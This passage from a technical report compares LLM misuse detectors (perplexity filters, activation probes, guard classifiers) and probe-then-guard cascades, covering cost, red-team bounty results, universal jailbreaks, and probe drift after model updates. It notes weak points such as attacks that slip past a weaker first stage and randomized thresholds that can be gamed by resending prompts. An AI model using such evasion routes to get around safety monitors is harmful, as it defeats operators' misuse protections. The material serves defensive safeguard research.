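| Short harmful request in a very long document | Misses it if worded plainly (inferred) | Missed 6% to 55% (measured) | Missed 0% to 99%, depending on how it combines scores (measured) |
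| Attack spread over several turns | Misses it if worded plainly (inferred) | Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% (measured) | Selected Gemini probe missed 26% (measured) |
| Harmless request on a dangerous topic | Rarely flags it (inferred) | Can flag many (measured) | Can flag many (measured) |
| Harmless text in a rare language | Flags too much (measured) | One guard flagged none in Swahili (measured) | Unknown |
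| Case whose label depends on a supplied rule | Ignores the rule (inferred) | One guard that receives the rule mostly ignored it (measured) | Ignored the rule (measured) |

A perplexity filter mainly helps by catching gibberish that the other detectors miss. It adds little for a company with a good guard, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard missed only 2% of prompts with a suffix. It could add much more for a company that relies on a simple probe, because the middle-layer probe in the same study missed 78% of those prompts with Vicuna.

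Combining a probe with a guard is more useful, because each can recognise harm in fluent text and neither reliably catches all of it. On the 431 narrative rewrites from Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 38. If the probe missed every rewrite that Flash missed, both would miss 89, and adding the probe to Flash would catch no more of these attacks. A developer can easily measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same prompts and counting the ones both miss.

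In published tests, attackers who adapted to the detector usually got past perplexity filters, often got past simple probes, and less often got past guard classifiers, though the rates depended heavily on the attack method. A joint miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore likely to be too low when an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that both detectors miss.

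## Running a cheap detector before a costly one

Averaging the scores of a probe and a guard catches more attacks than either alone, but the guard then has to run on all the traffic. A cascade avoids most of that computation by screening every input with a detector that needs little compute and escalating only some inputs to a second detector that needs more.

### Two escalation rules

The simplest rule uses a single threshold t for the first detector's score S₁:

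- if S₁ ≤ t, the system allows the input;
- if S₁ > t, the second detector's result applies.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this rule to compare first stages for detecting prompts about biological weapons. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and escalated only the uncertain band between them:

- if S₁ ≤ t₁, the system allows the input;
- if t₁ < S₁ < t₂, the second detector's result applies;
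- if S₁ ≥ t₂, the system flags the input without consulting the second detector.

The upper threshold saves little computation on live traffic, because few inputs are harmful. If one prompt in ten thousand is an attack, flagging every attack without running the second detector avoids running it on only 0.01% of the traffic. The upper threshold matters more for accuracy. It lets the system catch an attack that the first detector flags and the second would miss, but it also lets the first detector cause false alarms by itself.

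When the first detector has a single threshold, the system flags an input only if both detectors score it highly enough. Adding the first detector therefore can't increase false alarms or catch anything the second would miss, as long as the second detector's threshold stays the same. But it may allow the developer to lower that threshold.

Suppose a guard classifier catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. A probe runs first and sends the guard 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch 88% of attacks and flag 0.005% of harmless prompts. The developer could then lower the guard's threshold until the guard alone would flag 2% of harmless prompts, because the combined false-positive rate would still be only 0.1% (5% of 2%). If the guard alone catches 97% of attacks at the lower threshold, the two together would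 catch 95%, compared with 90% for the guard alone at the same false-positive rate. Real detectors share some false alarms, so the gain would be smaller.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that, at some settings, their cascade did slightly better than its second stage alone, which was their strongest classifier. They attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors, so a first stage with a low threshold removes many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections. When the first stage's threshold was high, however, a cascade could do worse than its first stage alone, because it treats every input below that threshold as harmless.

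### What a cascade costs

If the first detector costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the system escalates a share f of inputs, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f c₂.

A cascade takes less computation than running the second detector on everything if c₁ is less than (1 − f)c₂. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measure f on harmless inputs only, because they assume harmful ones make up a negligible share of traffic. The formula assumes that escalated inputs take as much computation as average ones. If the first stage mostly escalates long documents, the cascade will take more computation than the formula predicts.

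Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built two cascades that illustrate the formula. The first used two exchange classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4. They fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a model about a third as large and as costly for the first stage, which escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the cost is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total, which matches the reported share. The later system uses a probe as its first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe adds almost no compute, the total falls to about 0.055, or one-eighth of 0.43, which also matches the reported saving.

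Escalating less traffic saves little when the first stage is itself a guard. Halving the escalated share would lower the two-guard cascade's cost by only about 12%, compared with 50% for the probe cascade.

The two-guard cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier that came before it. Most of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which alone used three times less computation than its predecessor. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

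The probe cascade uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, and 3.5% as much as the original pair of input and output classifiers. If that pair still added 23% to the computation needed to run the protected model, the probe cascade would add about 0.8%.

The best first stage depends on how much computation is available. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several first stages, using a retrained copy of the full protected model as the second stage. The moving-average probe and the retrained last layer worked best, reducing the system's computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The retrained layer was generally more accurate, but the probe did better when total computation had to stay below 5% of the full model's, because it left more for the second stage. In their illustrative figures, with a total of 5%, a probe that uses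 0.1% leaves enough to send 4.9% of inputs to the second stage, while a retrained layer that uses 4.25% leaves enough for only 0.75%.

A cascade also limits delay, since only escalated inputs have to wait for the second stage.

### The production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5

The probe cascade protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in four steps:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange from the model's hidden states while the model writes its answer.
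2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two raw scores: z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(guard).
4. If the combined score exceeds a second threshold, the system refuses.

Because of the third step, the decision depends on both the probe's score and the guard's. Suppose the system refuses when the combined score exceeds 2. If the probe gives 3 and the guard gives 1, the combined score is 2.1, and the system refuses the exchange even though the guard's score is low. If the probe gives 0.5 and the guard gives 3.5, the combined score is 1.85, and the system allows the exchange. An attacker who keeps the probe's score low therefore benefits even after escalation.

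Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first tried a similar design, with equal weights, on their fixed set of jailbreak attempts. It stopped more attacks than the guard alone while using a hundredth of the computation, which implies it escalated about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalates more than five times that share, which takes more computation but leaves a larger margin for attacks that lower the probe's score.

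The production system ran in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, processing live traffic and recording the results without affecting users. At the measured rates, the probe would escalate about 55,000 of every million queries, and the system would refuse about 500. More than 99% of the escalated queries would therefore still get an answer, whereas a probe that refused 5.5% of queries by itself would be unusable.

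Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also paid outside testers to attack both cascades, using the same definition of a high-risk vulnerability as in their test of the exchange classifier:

| | Two guards | Probe, then guard |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Share escalated | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Compute relative to the original pair of classifiers | 27.8% | 3.5% |
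| Production queries flagged | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Queries by testers | 569,000 | about 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |

The probe cascade flagged about 40% more production queries than the two-guard cascade, although the systems protected different models and their traffic may have differed too. These figures are not evidence that adding a probe reduced false alarms, but the probe has the clear advantage of needing less compute.

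Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the probe cascade as the most robust system they tested. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and none found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, its lower vulnerability rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. If the two cascades were equally vulnerable and the six discoveries were spread at random over the 767,000 queries, the probe cascade would have at most one about half the time. The same calculation comparing the probe cascade with the original pair of classifiers, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, gives about 15%. The results are therefore consistent with the probe cascade being more robust, but also with no difference.

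The one successful attack took 30 hours to find, which is longer than the fastest discovery on any earlier system but shorter than the two-guard cascade's average of 33 hours.

Changes to the test may have made the newer systems look worse than they are. For both cascades, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, which made their work more efficient.

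### Choosing the uncertain band for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues placed one of their probes in front of a prompted Gemini model and developed a method for choosing the two thresholds. It starts by sending every prompt in a labelled set to the language model, then lets the probe take over the prompts for which this does the least damage:

1. Sort the prompts by their probe score.
2. For each number k, compute the error added by marking the k lowest-scoring prompts as harmless instead of asking the language model: L(k) = Σ (ℓ₀ − ℓ), summed over those prompts. Here ℓ₀ is the loss from marking a prompt as harmless and ℓ is the loss from following the language model.
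3. Compute R(k) in the same way for marking the k highest-scoring prompts as harmful.
4. Repeatedly take the step, at either end, that adds the least error for each language-model call it saves.

The two thresholds can be set separately because moving one doesn't change the error at the other end of the score range. A cascade can also have a lower error than the language model alone. If the ten lowest-scoring prompts are all harmless and the language model would flag one of them, letting the probe classify them saves ten calls to the language model and removes a false alarm.

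For some budgets, the best policy is to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by resending a prompt until the more lenient pair applies. They also show that fixed thresholds can always achieve the lowest error, so a developer who mainly wants accuracy can use those.

In the paper's main result, the cascade sends about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and has a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures are hard to reconcile, because if the probe costs almost nothing, escalating 8% of inputs should cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix gives the escalated share for the same policy as about 3%, which would bring the cost to about one-thirty-third. The cost could still be one-fiftieth if the escalated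 prompts are much shorter than average, which is plausible because the test set includes prompts of up to a million tokens.

The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent ranking of the methods. They varied the thresholds and plotted the resulting error on the test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter. But the options include escalating everything and escalating nothing, so the best policy on the test data can't have a higher error there than Flash or the probe alone, even if combining them has no real benefit. A test on new prompts with thresholds fixed in advance would be more convincing.

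Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning tokens. The second stage should evidently be the most accurate detector for the task, which isn't always the largest model.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. This statement refers only to the probes, and the paper presents the cascade as an experiment.

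### OpenAI's topical first tier

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage detects dangerous topics rather than harmful requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote the company's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. They instead train their own first stage to recognise jailbreak attempts.

OpenAI describes the version for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, as a two-tier system that scans messages in all conversations. The first tier checks whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, compares the content with a detailed list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

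For Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, the first tier combines classifiers on the models' activations with an updated version of the older topical classifiers. A flag from any of them triggers escalation. Luna, the smallest model, has only topical classifiers.

Recognising a topic is easier than recognising intent, and simple probes are well suited to it. In Schwarz's tests, probes caught nearly all harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless ones on the same topics. That would be a serious fault in a detector used to refuse requests, but a first tier that screens by topic is supposed to escalate both. The drawback is the extra compute needed for the reasoning model to process a lot of ordinary biology homework and security work.

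Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers that run during generation in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then blocks or resumes it. A false alarm is less disruptive than with a classifier that cuts answers off permanently, since a legitimate user only has to wait.

OpenAI tested the complete two-tier system on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, and reports the share of high-risk content that it flagged:

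| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, checking prompts as well as answers adds 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity. The two checks would then miss mostly the same cybersecurity cases. The examples were deliberately hard, so the system probably catches a larger share of misuse in ordinary traffic. But these figures can't be compared with other detectors' results because they come without a false-positive rate.

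OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards active. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These results include the model's own refusals, so they don't show how much the cascade contributed.

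Astra has a separate misalignment monitor that runs alongside the misuse detectors. It reads the model's written reasoning and actions to check whether the model is acting outside the user's instructions.

### Attacks that the second stage never reads

The main objection to cascades is that an attack only has to fool the weaker detector. If the first stage escalates a share e of attacks and the second flags a share d of those, a one-threshold cascade catches

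e × d

of all attacks. When the first stage escalates 80% of them, even a perfect second stage can't raise the total above 80%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to develop prompts that reliably avoid the first stage, so a cascade that does well on a fixed test set may do much worse against people who adapt to it. They did not test this. Kramár and colleagues didn't test their cascade against such attackers either, and they state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

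One response is to set the first detector's threshold low, so that it escalates more traffic. In their two-guard cascade, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. They could do this because a false alarm in the first stage only adds computation. However, a threshold chosen on known attacks may not be low enough for new ones.

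A developer can look for missed attacks by running the guard on a random sample of the inputs that the first stage did not escalate. Sampling 1% of them would add about 0.01 to the probe cascade's cost of 0.055. But if one prompt in ten thousand is harmful, the sample from a million prompts would contain at most about one attack, so the check would be slow to reveal a weakness.

Red-teaming the whole cascade gives more direct evidence. The two-guard cascade had almost the same vulnerability rate as the earlier exchange classifier, which read everything, so adding a weaker first stage did not noticeably help the testers. But the cascade's second stage was also a newer model, and a stronger second stage could have offset the attacks that the first stage missed.

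Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-guard cascade, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists.

OpenAI's first tier may be harder to avoid, because an attacker has to hide the topic as well as the intent. For the larger models, the attacker also has to get past both types of topical classifier. OpenAI tested the complete safeguards with automated searches for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the best universal jailbreak they found, the model solved 83.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when blocking was off, 10.0% when it was on, and none after further fixes. The drop to 10.0% is good evidence that the safeguards stopped attacks that the model itself did not refuse, but the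 final 0% shows only that OpenAI fixed this particular attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more success against GPT-5.6, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. UK AISI's testers could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the exact policy wording and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. The results don't show whether the attacks avoided escalation to the reasoning model or got past the reasoning model after escalation. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

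## Who can deploy each detector and what keeps it working

Anthropic and OpenAI can put probes in their cascades because they run the models and can access their activations. A company that uses another firm's model through an API, which accepts and returns text, usually has to rely on text-based detectors.

### Access to text and hidden states

| Detector | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
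| Perplexity filter with a separate reference model | Text | Anyone who has the text |
| Perplexity filter that reuses the protected model | The model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens | The host, or a customer whose provider returns these probabilities |
| Guard classifier | Text, and for some guards a policy | Anyone who has the text |
| Activation probe | Hidden states at every token it scores | The host |
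| Retrained last layer | Hidden states and the model's weights | The host |

A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can fit a probe to it without the developer's help. The probe needs access to the model's hidden states. Sadhu and colleagues consider this an advantage for a company monitoring its own model, but not for a third-party auditor, who would need the host's cooperation.

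An API customer could run a small open model on the same text as the protected model and train a probe on the small model's hidden states. In practice this would be a guard classifier, because it needs its own forward pass. The small model might also fail to decode a cipher that the protected model can decode.

Customers may need their own guard classifier even if the provider already runs probes. The provider's detectors enforce the provider's policy, and a homework service for children will probably want stricter rules.

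### Products that use several models

Many products send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, or switch models when one is busy. One guard classifier can check the text from all of them, but each model needs its own probe. Probe coverage can therefore be uneven, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, whose smallest model has no activation classifiers.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The transferred probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same size.

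They then tried to make probes portable by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

1. They run the same few hundred anchors through every model.
2. For a new text, they join the hidden states from all layers into one vector u and measure its angle to the corresponding vector v of each anchor in the same model: arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ).
3. They train the probe on this list of angles instead of on the hidden states.
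4. To move the probe, they run the anchors through the new model and apply the old probe unchanged.

The list has one entry per anchor, so it has the same length for every model. The method works if the angles between texts are similar in both models, even when the models' hidden states are very different. Moving a probe to a new model requires no labelled examples from that model.

Bakker and Louizos tested this with probes that predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would call a model's answer unsafe. They used prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and ToxicChat:

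| Where the anchored probe was used | AUROC on BeaverTails | AUROC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| On the model it was trained on (average of six models) | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| On another of the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| On OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| On Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| On gpt-oss-20b | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models come from families that were not used to train or choose the probes. Their BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their answers were unsafe, or roughly two to ten answers in a test set of 200. Even so, the probe for gpt-oss-20b is too weak on both collections to be useful. The losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false-positive rate, which is still far too high for live traffic. A company with several models should therefore expect to fit a probe for each, although an anchored probe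 could provide some protection while the company collects data for a new one.

### When the protected model changes

The old probe cannot run after a model update that changes the length of the hidden states. Updates that keep the same length are more dangerous because the probe still produces scores, and the software gives no warning that those scores have changed meaning.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates quantised the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, and the others fine-tuned it by training a small set of added weights. The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests after quantisation and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of tests on probes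 for personal information, 36% on probes for harmful prompts and 8% on probes for prompts that the model should refuse.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the hidden states, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used.

AUROC can also stay the same while the detector stops working as intended. Suppose a company tests a probe with a threshold of 2 on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts:

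| Score before the update | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 to 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 1 to 2 | 80 | 25 |
| Below 1 | 910 | 15 |

The probe flags 10 harmless prompts, or 1%, and catches 60% of the harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 1, all prompts that used to score above 1 exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate rises to 9% and the detection rate to 85%. If the update lowers every score by 1 instead, the rates fall to 0.1% and 30%. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to each doesn't change their order.

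Shire and Kim tested for this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They fitted linear probes to hidden states averaged over the prompt and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. Their main results cover 18 tests of 16 updates, as they tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well.

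In the worst case, updating Mistral 7B from its base version to its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed attention.

Most of the nine tests in the first group replaced a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second group covered new releases of instruction-tuned models and individual steps of their training. In this group, the rate at least doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other six. In both tests where it at least doubled, the prompt format had changed along with the weights, so the weights may not be the only cause. The second group is closer to an ordinary product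 update, because companies rarely offer a base model to users.

The one large fall came from an update to the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The false-positive rate dropped to about one-eighteenth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. For a company, a drop in detection is probably worse than a sudden rise in false alarms. False alarms would soon bring complaints, but harmful prompts are so rare that the drop could go unnoticed for months.

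A uniform shift in scores doesn't fully explain the changes. In the second group, Shire and Kim shifted the old scores to the new average, which reproduced the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases. Adjusting for the spread of the scores as well raised this to 90.5%.

### Resetting the threshold

The simplest way to detect the problem is to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and count how many exceed the old threshold. In the first group, across all the layers tested, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of the cases with such a change.

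The developer can use the same prompts to reset the threshold, by sorting their new scores and picking the value that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in each of the first nine tests. It requires no new labels, but the developer must have kept the prompts, not just their old scores. The stored prompts should also resemble current traffic, and they must be protected from tampering because the new threshold depends on them.

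Individual resets vary around those averages. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold depends on about ten of them, so one reset can easily miss the target by a third. A 0.1% threshold would depend on a single prompt, so a company that wants such a low rate should store tens of thousands of prompts.

Resetting the threshold also can't restore accuracy that the probe has lost. After the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts at the old threshold but 35.1% after the reset, slightly less than the 39.6% it caught before the update. If the probe catches too few harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, the developer has to refit it. Sadhu and colleagues found that ten labelled pairs were enough to refit their probe after fine-tuning, with an AUROC within 0.007 of the original. However, their compliance cases were unusually easy to recognise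 from wording.

Duan recommends a different repair, in which the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and learns a mapping from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This restored the AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that such a mapping didn't reliably restore the false-positive rate. The rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one fitting method and in 13 of 27 with another. A developer who uses this repair should still check the threshold afterwards.

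The study used open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results, but Shire and Kim didn't test the attention and rolling-mean designs that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini. They also didn't examine a production system, and they assume that a company leaves its probe unchanged when the model changes. A developer that builds both the model and the probe would probably refit the probe before release. A company that hosts someone else's open model and installs a new version as a routine upgrade seems more likely to keep the old probe.

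### Changing a guard's policy

Replacing the protected model doesn't change how a guard classifier processes text, so the guard doesn't need refitting by default. Its error rates on answers may still shift if the new model writes differently, for example by discussing dangerous topics in more detail before refusing. A quick test on the new model's answers is therefore sensible.

Guard classifiers mainly need maintenance when the company's rules change. A company can switch off a category in a guard with fixed categories, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that structural changes to Llama Guard's categories need retraining. Guards that receive a written policy are supposed to avoid retraining, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

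*LPG* (2026), the paper that introduced Latent Policy Guard, tested whether three other models follow the policy they are given. It took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built for custom policies, switched in only 36%. If a company deleted a rule from DynaGuard's policy, the guard would therefore often still enforce it. Latent Policy Guard rarely changed its verdict when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule with its opposite.

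Training can make guards more reliable when the rules change. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on the same content under many versions of the rules, with exemptions added, definitions narrowed or priorities changed. The correct label changes with the rules, so the guard can't succeed by memorising which content is bad. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. Its benchmark pairs each of 265 images with about seven or eight policies, and existing guards were unreliable when the policy changed. Training on matched cases just inside and just outside a rule was essential to improving reliability.

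A company can use the same kind of matched cases to test an edited policy. For each change, it needs a few examples that should get a different verdict under the new rule and a few that shouldn't. If the guard's verdicts on the first set don't change, the company has to retrain the guard or choose another one, regardless of the product's description.

Developers also need to test detectors on both harmful and harmless examples of each new language and attack. The guard that Feng and colleagues tested raised no false alarms in Swahili, but a guard that didn't work in Swahili might also raise none and miss every harmful conversation. When a new attack appears, a developer who generates training data from a constitution can add the attack to that process and retrain the guard. The new examples are useful for probes too, since a probe fitted to old attacks can be as outdated as a guard.

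### Guard thresholds on new traffic

A guard's threshold can also stop working when neither the guard nor the protected model has changed. Sadhu and colleagues had to reset Qwen3Guard's threshold before the guard was useful on compliance cases. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports a milder example, in which a general model judged images. A threshold that flagged 5.0% of harmless training examples flagged only 1.1% on other data.

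*UniGuard* sets a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without special calibration training decided only 34% to 42%. People or a stronger model would then have to review 58% to 66% of cases, about three times the planned 20%.

Researchers often measure the reliability of a guard's confidence with the expected calibration error. They sort the guard's verdicts into groups by confidence and compute

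ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a guard is 90% confident in a group of verdicts but only 80% of them are right, that group's gap is 10 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested but had less reliable confidence, and that Qwen3Guard made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence.

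Poor calibration isn't necessarily a problem for blocking, because a developer can set the threshold by measuring false alarms on harmless traffic. Scores that barely vary are harder to fix. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that reasons before answering gave 99.8% of its verdicts a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which left no useful range for adjusting the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, this reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. The guard that gives only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which simple rescaling reduced to 1.5%. Companies that want a reasoning guard to follow complicated policies may therefore have to accept less control over false alarms.

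### Maintaining a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter with its own reference model is unaffected by changes to the protected model. If it uses the protected model's probabilities instead, every update changes its scores and the developer has to reset the threshold, as with a probe. Changing the reference model can greatly affect the false-positive rate, which varied more than sixfold between reference models in Jain and colleagues' tests.

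A perplexity filter's threshold also depends on what users send. If a chat service adds a coding assistant or opens in a new country, its harmless traffic will contain more text to which a small English-language model assigns low probability. The operator again has to reset the threshold on recent harmless prompts, but has no policy to update.

### Explaining a flag

A reviewer needs to know why a detector flagged a conversation, and a blocked user may want to appeal. A windowed perplexity filter can highlight the stretch of text with the highest score. The highlight fully explains the calculation, but it shows only that the text is unusual. Even so, a legitimate user who sees a pasted error log highlighted can remove it and try again.

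Guards can give more useful explanations because they can name a category of harm, cite a rule or write out their reasoning, all of which a reviewer can dispute. Reviewers should check these explanations against the conversation, because a plausible one may not be what determined the verdict. Latent Policy Guard, for example, usually cited the right rule, but the rule's content had little effect on its verdicts.

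A probe outputs a score, and some designs also indicate which part of the text produced it. The rolling-means probe of Kramár and colleagues takes its score from one stretch of ten tokens, so a system could show a reviewer where the score peaked. A MultiMax score is harder to trace because its parts can come from unrelated places in a long document. Even a clear peak can mislead, because a token's hidden state also carries information from earlier text. The highlighted words may be harmless, and the text that raised the score may be several paragraphs earlier.

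If the guard makes the final decision in a cascade, its output can include the explanation that the probe lacks. Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines both scores, so it can refuse an exchange that the guard alone would have allowed. In that case the guard's output gives no reason for the refusal, and a person has to read the exchange to check whether the refusal was right.
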